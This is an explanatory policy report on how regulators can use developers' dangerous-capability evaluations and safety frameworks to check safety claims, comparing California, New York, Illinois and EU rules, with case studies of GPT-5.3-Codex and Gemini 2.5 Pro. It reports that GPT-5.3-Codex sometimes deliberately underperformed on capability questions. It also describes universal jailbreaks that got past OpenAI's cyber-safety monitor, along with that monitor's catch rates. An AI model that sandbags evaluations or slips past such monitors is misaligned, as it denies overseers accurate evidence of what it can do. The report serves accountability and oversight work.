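# How regulators use published dangerous-capability evaluations to check AI developers' safety claims

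## What developers publish about dangerous capabilities, and what they claim from it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help a person make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests before release and publish results in a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards and which some developers call a model card. Developers then cite the results to support important statements about how risky the model is (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*). A safety claim is a public statement that a model's risk is acceptable or that the company has kept to its own safety rules. An official checking a safety claim usually starts with the system card.

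### How the tests work

Developers test mainly in three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a model that writes and runs software, includes an example of each.

For biology, OpenAI gave the model 108 questions about common laboratory protocols. Each question introduced a serious error into a protocol and described what went wrong in the lab as a result, and the model had to explain the fix. OpenAI also gave the test to 19 scientists with doctorates, and the model scored below their median of 42%. For cyber, OpenAI placed the model in an emulated computer network. In one scenario, it had to notice that an internal server was running a modified program, find a copy of that program, identify its flaw from the compiled code and use the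 flaw to run commands on the server. For autonomy, OpenAI gave the model a large internal code base and a written request for a change, let it edit the files, and graded the result with tests that the model could not see. Autonomy is the least well measured of these areas. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of autonomy over long tasks and relied on substitutes.

The laboratory questions are a question set, the simplest format, with fixed items and a score. Question sets are easy to repeat across models, but they become less useful once developers train on material containing them. Scale AI, a data company, therefore kept private the 600 questions in DualChem, a chemistry test it built with a US government institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A good score also does not show whether the model can act on what it knows.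 Agent tasks, such as the network scenario and the code-editing test, examine this by giving the model tools and a goal. A common agent task in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of text.

In red-teaming, people attack a model or its safeguards to try to obtain what the developer means to withhold. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, which gets past the safeguards on request after request. Human uplift studies are trials that measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search, often by assigning participants at random. These trials come closest to what officials want to know, since harm depends on what a person can do with the model, but they are hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic ran a controlled trial of how much its Claude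 4 models help people acquire and plan bioweapons, and McCaslin and colleagues caution that third parties may learn little from such a trial if they cannot scrutinise the method.

Every format depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Results also depend on whether the tester leaves the safeguards on. A pre-mitigation test runs the model without them to show what it can do, and a post-mitigation test runs it with them to show what users can get from it. In practice, the two are hard to separate fully. On one biology question set, OpenAI found that an earlier model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, refused or held back on 30% of the questions, which lowered its score for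 reasons unrelated to its knowledge. When OpenAI decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need more safeguards, it counts such refusals as successes.

### From model cards to safety frameworks

The system card developed from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a standard way to report a model's basic details, performance and evaluation results. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations were a key part of the voluntary commitments that leading developers made to the White House that year. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), developers agreed to share details of their models with the Commerce Department and to follow government guidelines for tests and transparency reports.

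A system card reports what a developer found. Officials also need the developer's safety framework, which sets out in advance what the developer will test for and which safeguards it will apply at each level of capability. A capability threshold is the level at which a framework requires more safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that the first company piloted a framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. Nine of the twelve had set capability thresholds. The other three (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) had not, so their test results could not be compared with one. Only seven companies had said they intended to test in a way that does not underestimate the model.

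A company could break these promises without facing a legal penalty for the breach itself. That began to change when California's law took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois are due to follow in January 2027. Under these laws, developers publish a transparency report for a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as one. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also give the EU's AI Office a confidential Model Report.

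### One model from test to release

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 under the second version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each risk area has two capability thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at "Critical" opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development.

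OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. No test measures this directly, so OpenAI sets scores on automated tests that indicate a model may have reached the threshold. Staff compile the results in an internal Capabilities Report, and a group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, decides what they mean. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews an internal Safeguards Report and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. The company then publishes its results and reasoning, though it may redact or summarise them.

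OpenAI's score on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and by December the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. It matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises. On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 of these challenges three times each, so the gain amounts to about three of 102 attempts. The model improved more on the emulated networks, solving 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if at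 least one of 16 attempts succeeded, so the score reflects the model's best performance and is a poor guide to its reliability.

OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule it out, and would treat it as High as a precaution. It called good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient, since the emulated networks had no defenders who might notice an intruder and few of the distractions of a real network. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, also found that it solved none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage attacks. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had less carefully announced it as the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. The card's wording is a better basis for an official's assessment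 than Altman's.

The precaution determined which safeguards OpenAI applied. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used automated monitors to read conversations on cyber topics, tracked suspicious accounts, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. It released the model to paying ChatGPT users but withheld full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. The system card came out the same day, so the publication lag (the number of days between a model's first availability outside the company and the publication of its test results) was zero, not counting the outside testers who had early access.

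### Three kinds of claim

The card contains three kinds of safety claim, and each needs its own evidence.

One kind of claim is that the model cannot do the harmful thing. OpenAI made this claim about GPT-5.3-Codex and AI self-improvement, stating that its results ruled out the High level, which is roughly the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. As evidence, it reported that the model did about as well as its predecessors on a code-editing test and slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex on 20 engineering problems from OpenAI's own history. Such claims depend on elicitation, or how well testers draw out a model's abilities, and assume that the model is trying. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities in fields such as biology and chemistry. This does not overturn the self-improvement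 result, but it gives an official a reason to ask how OpenAI checked for deliberate underperformance in its own tests.

By treating the model as High in cyber and biology, OpenAI gave up the claim that the model lacks dangerous capabilities in those areas. Its case for release then rested on the claim that its safeguards are sufficient. The relevant evidence is how often those safeguards fail under attack, and the published figures are mixed. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the main monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts and 88.8% of the model responses that it should have caught. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against this monitor and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed one in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, that jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests.

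OpenAI nevertheless judged the remaining risk "sufficiently minimized". It argued that jailbreaks are hard to find, that it can still detect and ban people who use them, and that it can fix known ones quickly. The ten hours considerably weaken the first argument, although OpenAI noted that skilled teams succeed faster and that the monitor is only one of several layers. The other two arguments depend on how well the company detects and responds to misuse after release, and the card gives far fewer numbers on that.

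The remaining kind of claim is that the company followed its own framework. Test results alone cannot settle this, because it depends on what the framework required and what the company did. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm of its own accord, as a requirement for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cyber. Internal use is a developer's own use or testing of a model before outside customers can access it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also act autonomously over long periods. That reading bears on a later dispute over whether the company complied.

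Developers also revise their frameworks. The second version of OpenAI's dropped persuasion as a tracked danger and removed the levels below High. In August 2026 the company announced another rewrite (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed a model at Critical in cyber for the first time. The April 2025 text requires the company to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Because OpenAI's obligations depend heavily on which version was in force at the time, an official checking compliance needs a dated copy. Even a developer that fully complies can release a dangerous model if its framework is weak.

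### Regulators and testers

A regulator is a public body that, unlike most readers of system cards, has legal power to demand information, order changes or seek penalties. In the European Union this is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. In the United States, the attorneys general of California and Illinois enforce their states' laws on frontier models. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that New York has assigned its law, the RAISE Act, to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust within the state's Department of Financial Services. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive statements by companies in general, which may include false safety claims.

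Outside testers are government institutes, non-profits, contractors or other bodies that evaluate a model they did not develop. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. Both are government bodies, but they are not regulators because they cannot order changes or penalise a developer. New York is trying to bring testing and regulation closer together. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new state-backed centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the New York office review the frameworks that companies submit.

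The federal government now publishes less of this evidence. It has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and by November 2026 the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month that the White House had not released the text. State officials may have to request federal test results if they want to compare them with a developer's own.

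## What the law requires developers to publish, and when

To check a safety claim, an official first has to establish what the developer had to publish and by what date. Otherwise the official may mistake a thin report for a violation when the law required nothing more, or overlook a missing one. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force as of November 2026. The EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but most of the evidence goes to the AI Office and little is published.

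### Who and what California's law covers

California's governor approved Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its parent and any other affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

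Whether a developer must publish any test results depends on its revenue. A frontier developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less must publish only a basic report, which doesn't cover dangerous capabilities. It gives the developer's website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. A large developer, with revenue above $500 million, must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. The threshold applies to the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that passes $500 million during 2026 takes on the fuller duties on 1 January 2027. To determine which duties applied when a fast-growing company released a model, an official needs the company's accounts for the year before the release.

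The computing threshold is harder to check from outside, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. It also excludes any model trained with less, however well that model does on a test of dangerous capabilities. A later section of the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025). The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces.

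The duties concern only catastrophic risk, which has a precise meaning in the statute. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
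- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The wording on cyberattacks is narrower than the tests developers run. The definition covers expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it may not cover a finding that a model makes a human hacker much faster if the human stays in charge. It also excludes risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Human uplift studies are legally relevant because they compare a model with such sources.

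California's thresholds for catastrophic risk are also far lower than those for severe harm in OpenAI's April 2025 framework. A company that tests only for harm on OpenAI's scale could miss risks that California counts as catastrophic. An official should compare the two definitions before reading any results.

### What must be online, and by when

A large developer must publish its safety framework, called a frontier AI framework in the statute. The framework must explain the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards based on its assessments, uses third parties to assess risk, and protects unreleased models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The company must also follow the framework it publishes, so its commitments are legally binding in California.

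A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The wording appears to let a developer change its framework, release a model under the new version the next day and publish the change four weeks later. Until then, an outsider comparing the system card with the framework on the developer's website would be using an outdated version.

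The transparency report has a tighter deadline. A developer must publish it before, or at the same time as, it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer must include summaries of:

- the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement;
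- the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a developer can send an early version to an outside tester without publishing anything. A limited release to a handful of paying customers seems to count, since the statute sets no minimum number of users. If a company first offered a model to selected partners as a "preview", the official should find out how those partners used it. If they used it in their own work, the report was due on the day they got access.

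Assuming that GPT-5.3-Codex exceeded the computing threshold, OpenAI met the deadline by publishing a system card the day it released the model. The card also appears to cover the required content, but a card with the same headings and much weaker tests could also meet that requirement.

The duty to publish also ends at release. If researchers find a universal jailbreak a week later, or the developer finishes a slow human trial the following month, SB 53 does not require the developer to add the result to the report. The next report is due only when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. The developer could, however, face legal consequences for repeating a claim that the later result had made misleading.

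### Redactions and false statements

Developers may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Officials can therefore assess the stated reason for a redaction, and the full version should still exist during those five years.

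These rules do not obviously apply to a short summary. A company that reduces a 40-page test report to two sentences has redacted nothing from the published document, so it seems to have no duty under this provision to explain or retain what it left out. A developer with awkward results may be better off summarising them briefly than redacting a paragraph, so officials should treat the absence of redactions as weak evidence of openness.

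A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer may not make one about how it implements or complies with its framework. The ban also covers statements outside the documents the law requires, so a blog post or a chief executive's remark in an interview could violate it. A developer has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

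For an official checking a safety claim, this ban may matter more than the list of required contents. A developer can meet its publication duties with a fairly uninformative report, but any claim it makes about catastrophic risk must be consistent with what it knew.

### No standard for the tests

SB 53 does not specify which tests a developer must run. It sets no minimum level of elicitation, no number of attempts and no score at which the developer must hold a model back. The developer decides whether to test with safeguards on, off or both. It must disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, but need not use any.

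Developers may not even have to publish scores, because a sentence stating that the model stayed below the company's threshold for biological weapons is arguably a summary of a result. A company also has to summarise only the assessments it conducted under its own framework, so one that commits to little testing in its framework has little to report. The statute does require large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds, which some companies in METR's review had not set.

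In its findings, the legislature says that not all developers report consistently and sufficiently, and it calls for "[m]andatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Yet the sections that impose duties set no standard format or method. They encourage developers to match or exceed industry best practices but do not require it.

There is a reasonable case for this approach. Ziosi and colleagues explain that companies hold much of the technical expertise, and that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what they claim. The approach also has a political explanation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reviewed state bills through June 2026 and found that the most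 demanding had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

Regulators need a standard to check a developer's safety claims against, and in practice that standard is the developer's own framework. Suppose a company's framework promises to test for biological risk with the safeguards off, but its system card reports only tests with them on. A regulator can ask whether the company broke its framework. If the framework made no such promise, the regulator has to rely on the ban on misleading statements, which is harder to apply because the company may have described its weak test accurately.

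### How New York and Illinois differ

Legislators in New York and Illinois copied much of California's law. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described New York's RAISE Act as harmonising with the existing rules. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, found the same core template in all three states. *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, described all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

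For New York's RAISE Act, an official should work from the final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repealed and replaced the 2025 version before that version took effect. Older summaries may describe duties that no longer exist. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the change brought the law closer to California's. The Illinois law, SB 315, is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026. The California, New York and Illinois laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk, and near-identical rules on redactions and false statements.

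| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework duty from 1 January 2028 |
| Trigger for the transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California, but access mainly for research does not count as deployment |
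| Risk content from large developers | Summaries of risk assessments, results, third-party involvement and other steps under the framework | The same | The same, in a machine-readable format |
| Deadline for the report | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
| Content of the framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten subjects | As in California |
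| Deadline for material framework changes | 30 days, with a justification | 30 days, with a justification | 30 days, with a justification |
| Recipient | The public, through the developer's website | The public; the state office may also require developers to send it their frameworks | The public, through the developer's website |

None of these laws requires a developer to send its transparency report to a regulator, so someone in the regulator's office has to notice a release, find the report and save a copy. Developers do have to send regulators confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

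A developer's framework might satisfy California with a paragraph on its general approach to setting thresholds, but New York requires a detailed description of how the developer handles them. The New York office can also add reporting or publication requirements by rule if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The duties in the statute are therefore a minimum, and an official there will need to check the office's current rules before deciding that a report is complete.

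Illinois seems to require transparency reports a year before it requires the frameworks they draw on. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that some duties begin only in 2028. The statute gives that later date for the framework and the audits but no separate date for the transparency report, which therefore seems to be due for releases from 1 January 2027. The report must summarise assessments conducted under the developer's framework, so a developer without one could argue that in 2027 it has nothing to summarise. The argument would be weak for a company that already publishes a framework for California, since the Illinois text does not limit the summaries to assessments under a framework that Illinois itself required.

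Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could help an official compare scores across many releases. But the statute does not define "machine-readable" or prescribe any fields, so two companies could both comply with files that a program could not usefully compare.

Both states will make it somewhat easier to see who is covered. Before large developers develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, they must file a disclosure statement there with details of their ownership and contacts. Each state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. If a well-known company were missing from the list, that would be an obvious reason to ask about its revenue and computing power.

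Federal law could change these requirements. In Illinois, a developer can declare that it will comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent on incident reporting and audits. To the extent that the developer meets the federal requirements, Illinois will treat it as complying with the whole Act, apparently including the duty to publish. The similar provisions in California and New York cover only incident reports. Shortly before Illinois signed its law, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared a draft in Congress with the state laws. The draft closely tracked the state requirements and raised the possibility of overriding them. An official should therefore confirm that the state duty still applies on the date of the release.

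### What the European Union makes public

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws and is stricter about testing, but it requires developers to publish much less. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, and the Act has no revenue test. Developers must evaluate such models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and the evaluation must include adversarial testing. They must also keep technical documentation that covers their evaluations and give it to the AI Office on request.

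The Act requires the developer to publish a summary of its training content, but not those evaluations. The summary helps copyright holders but reveals little about whether a model can assist with a biological weapon.

The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds detail to the Act's requirements but is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this another way. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out, so officials cannot assume that the Code's commitments apply to every large developer.

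Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory must give the AI Office its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. By the time the signatory places a model on the EU market, it must also supply a Model Report containing its reasons for releasing the model, its evaluation results, its safeguards and any reports from independent external evaluators. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay.

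Signatories to the Code agree to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a Model Report should describe the assessment results and safeguards at a high level, and the company can leave out material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The company need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies under the Code as similarly safe as, or safer than, one already assessed. The Code sets no deadline for publishing the summary.

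The EU gives its regulator, the AI Office, far better evidence than California's publication rules provide, but readers outside the AI Office may be worse off. A company that sells the same model in both places must still publish a report for California, which the AI Office can compare with the confidential report it receives. Officials in California or New York cannot make that comparison from public documents.

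### An example: an updated model in March 2027

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue in 2026 trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and released it that autumn. It then trains the model further with reinforcement learning and enables it to operate a computer by itself. On Monday 15 March 2027, it releases the new version to customers in the United States and the EU. The company has signed the Code and accepts that it has substantially modified the model.

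In California, the company's framework must already be online, along with a justification for any material change it made on or before 13 February. It may still have time to publish later changes. The transparency report must be public by the time customers get access, and it must contain the basic facts about the model and the four summaries for the new version. If the company has redacted anything, it must explain in the report what kind of material is missing and why, as far as it safely can.

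New York requires the same framework and report as California, and the same system card can serve both states. The company must also have a current disclosure statement on file in New York and meet any further publication rules the New York office has adopted. Illinois requires the company to provide the summaries in machine-readable form as well. It does not yet require the company to publish a framework, but anyone can read the one the company publishes for California.

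In the EU, the company may not have to publish anything about the new version's dangerous capabilities by 15 March. The Code requires it to finish updating its Model Report before it puts a deliberate change of this kind on the market, and to give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. If the company confirmed the update on the day of release, the AI Office would have access by 22 March. The company might publish a summary later or conclude that one was unnecessary.

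If the company decides the new version is not substantially modified, none of the three states requires it to publish a new report. The company must keep its framework online and the ban on misleading statements still applies, but the public may have no test results for the model that customers are now using.

All three statutes require a large developer's framework to describe how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, though Illinois's requirement starts in 2028. None of them defines "substantially modified", so each company writes its own test for when a new report is required. The statutes count later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold but do not specify how much fine-tuning makes a modification substantial.

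It is also unclear whether the model itself has to change. Giving an unchanged model new tools, letting it work on a problem for much longer or loosening the filter that blocks dangerous requests could each raise the risk more than a modest round of training, but a company could argue that none of these creates a modified version of the model. The Code is more specific. It says that an updated Model Report can be needed after changes that materially affect what the model can do, and its examples include further training, access to additional tools and more computing power while the model is running.

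A company might also update a model every month under the same name, with each update too small to meet its own criterion for a new report. After a year, customers could have a considerably more capable model than the one in the last report. The statutes do not specify whether the company should compare each update with the version before it or with the last version it reported on. Comparing it with the last reported version fits the purpose of the report much better, because the public has no results for the versions in between.

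An official who finds a new version without a new report should start with the criterion in the framework in force on the release date. If the criterion is specific, such as a set increase in training compute or in a test score, the official can check whether the new version met it. If it is as vague as the phrase in the statute, the official may struggle to show that the company missed a deadline. The launch announcement can still help, because a company that advertises a large improvement in cybersecurity or laboratory science will find it hard to argue that the modification was insubstantial.

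## Measuring how late the results arrive

A deadline tied to a model's release is useful only if officials can determine when the model was released and when the results were published. Both dates can be hard to determine because companies release models in stages, under labels such as "preview" and "experimental", and revise system cards after publishing them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, the publication lag could be zero, 22 or 94 days, depending on which dates are used.

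### How to build a release timeline

For each model, an official should record:

- the first day on which anyone outside the company, apart from testers, could use it;
- the day of general release, when any customer could use it;
- the day the first system card appeared;
- the date and content of every later revision;
- the day an outside tester's results first appeared.

The date of general release doesn't change the publication lag, but it shows how many people had access to the model before the results came out. A ten-day lag matters less if fifty companies had the model than if everyone did.

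Launch announcements and press reports usually establish the date of first access, but staged releases make it harder to determine. When Meta announced its Muse Spark model on 8 April 2026, it offered developers a private preview of the programming interface and planned to add the model to its consumer assistant over the following weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts Muse Spark multimodal reasoning model* (2026). Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires, gives the date the company placed Muse Spark on the EU market as "4/8/26". This means 8 April in the American date order, but a European official who read it as 4 August would conclude that Meta had published its safety report three months early.

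Publication dates are easier to lose, because a developer can overwrite them. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, has one date for each recent model, usually marked "Updated". For Gemini 2.5 Pro the date is 27 June 2025, 94 days after release, although the first card came out 22 days after release. The safest course is to save a copy of the card on the day of release and again after each revision. If nobody did, a web archive may have one. The campaign group PauseAI used copies archived on 17 April and 2 May 2025 to reconstruct what Google had published about Gemini 2.5 Pro and when.

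Two dates matter for an outside test, the day the tester got access and the day the results came out. Early access gives the developer a chance to fix problems before release, but the public learns nothing from the test until someone publishes the results. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but The Next Web reported the results only on 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out the model.

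The label a company gives a model can affect the date from which lateness is measured. Google DeepMind's list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, the company released it "as an experimental model only". If a label could postpone the starting date, a company could keep a model "experimental" for its whole life and never be late. It is better to base the date on what outsiders could do with the model, as California's law does, because members of the public who use it for their own work are customers, whatever the company calls the product.

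### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-documented case of a late model card. When Google announced the model on 25 March 2025, it said the model was ahead of its rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but it published no safety test results with the announcement. The table counts days from that date.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google offered the "Experimental" version to the public | 0 |
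| 2 April | A spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" | 8 |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini explained the missing card by the "experimental" label | 9 |
| 16 April | Google offered a "Preview" version and published the first card | 22 |
| 28 April | Google replaced the card with a 17-page version containing specific test results | 34 |
| 9 May | Google revised the card, corrected some results and added a newer version of the model | 45 |
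| 27 June | Google last updated the card | 94 |
| 29 August | Sixty British parliamentarians published a letter of complaint, and Google named outside testers | 157 |

Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six pages in the first card, while TIME counted eight, with only a brief section on safety tests. The version of 28 April contained far more. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' reports, found eight pages on severe risks and half a page on external tests. For an official checking whether the model had dangerous capabilities, 34 days is therefore a fairer measure of the lag than 22.

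Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller technical report once for each model family. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product, told TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests, used experimental releases to collect feedback from a limited group, and would publish a card at the production launch. But days before she spoke, Google had given the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

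The 9 May revision of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also weakens the distinction between the versions. In it, the company explained that the model it had previously identified as "Preview" would now appear as "Experimental (03-25)". For testing purposes, then, the model that got a card on 16 April was the one the public had been using since 25 March, so it is wrong to count the lag from the "Preview" launch and report it as zero days.

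It is less clear whether Google had finished its dangerous-capability tests by 25 March. In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) quote a Google spokesperson as saying that testing before release had included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". In the card, Google describes those separately from its safety framework tests, which are the ones that cover weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. The spokesperson didn't say whether Google had also run the framework tests.

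Google sets an alert threshold well below each capability threshold in its framework. If a model stays below the alert, the company assumes that models developed before the next round of testing won't reach the capability threshold. Google wrote in the card that its tests of the earlier Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any threshold. It may therefore have relied partly on tests of the old model when it released the new one. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suspected at the time that testing was unfinished, though he acknowledged that Google might have decided to hold back the results. A regulator with the power to demand records could settle the question by asking when each test ended.

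In the tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below every capability threshold but reached the alert level for one in cybersecurity, which is defined as help that cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. The alert seems to have worked as Google designed it, but the public had been using the model for weeks before learning of it.

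In the letter of 29 August, which PauseAI organised, the signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, commit to a timetable for safety reports, and name every outside tester with the dates of its tests.

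Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo checks "by UK AISI and other third-party testers" as part of development. But Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, only after the release on 25 March. It named the other testers as Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis but did not say when they tested the model. An official who read only Google's statement would probably assume that the British government had checked the model before its release.

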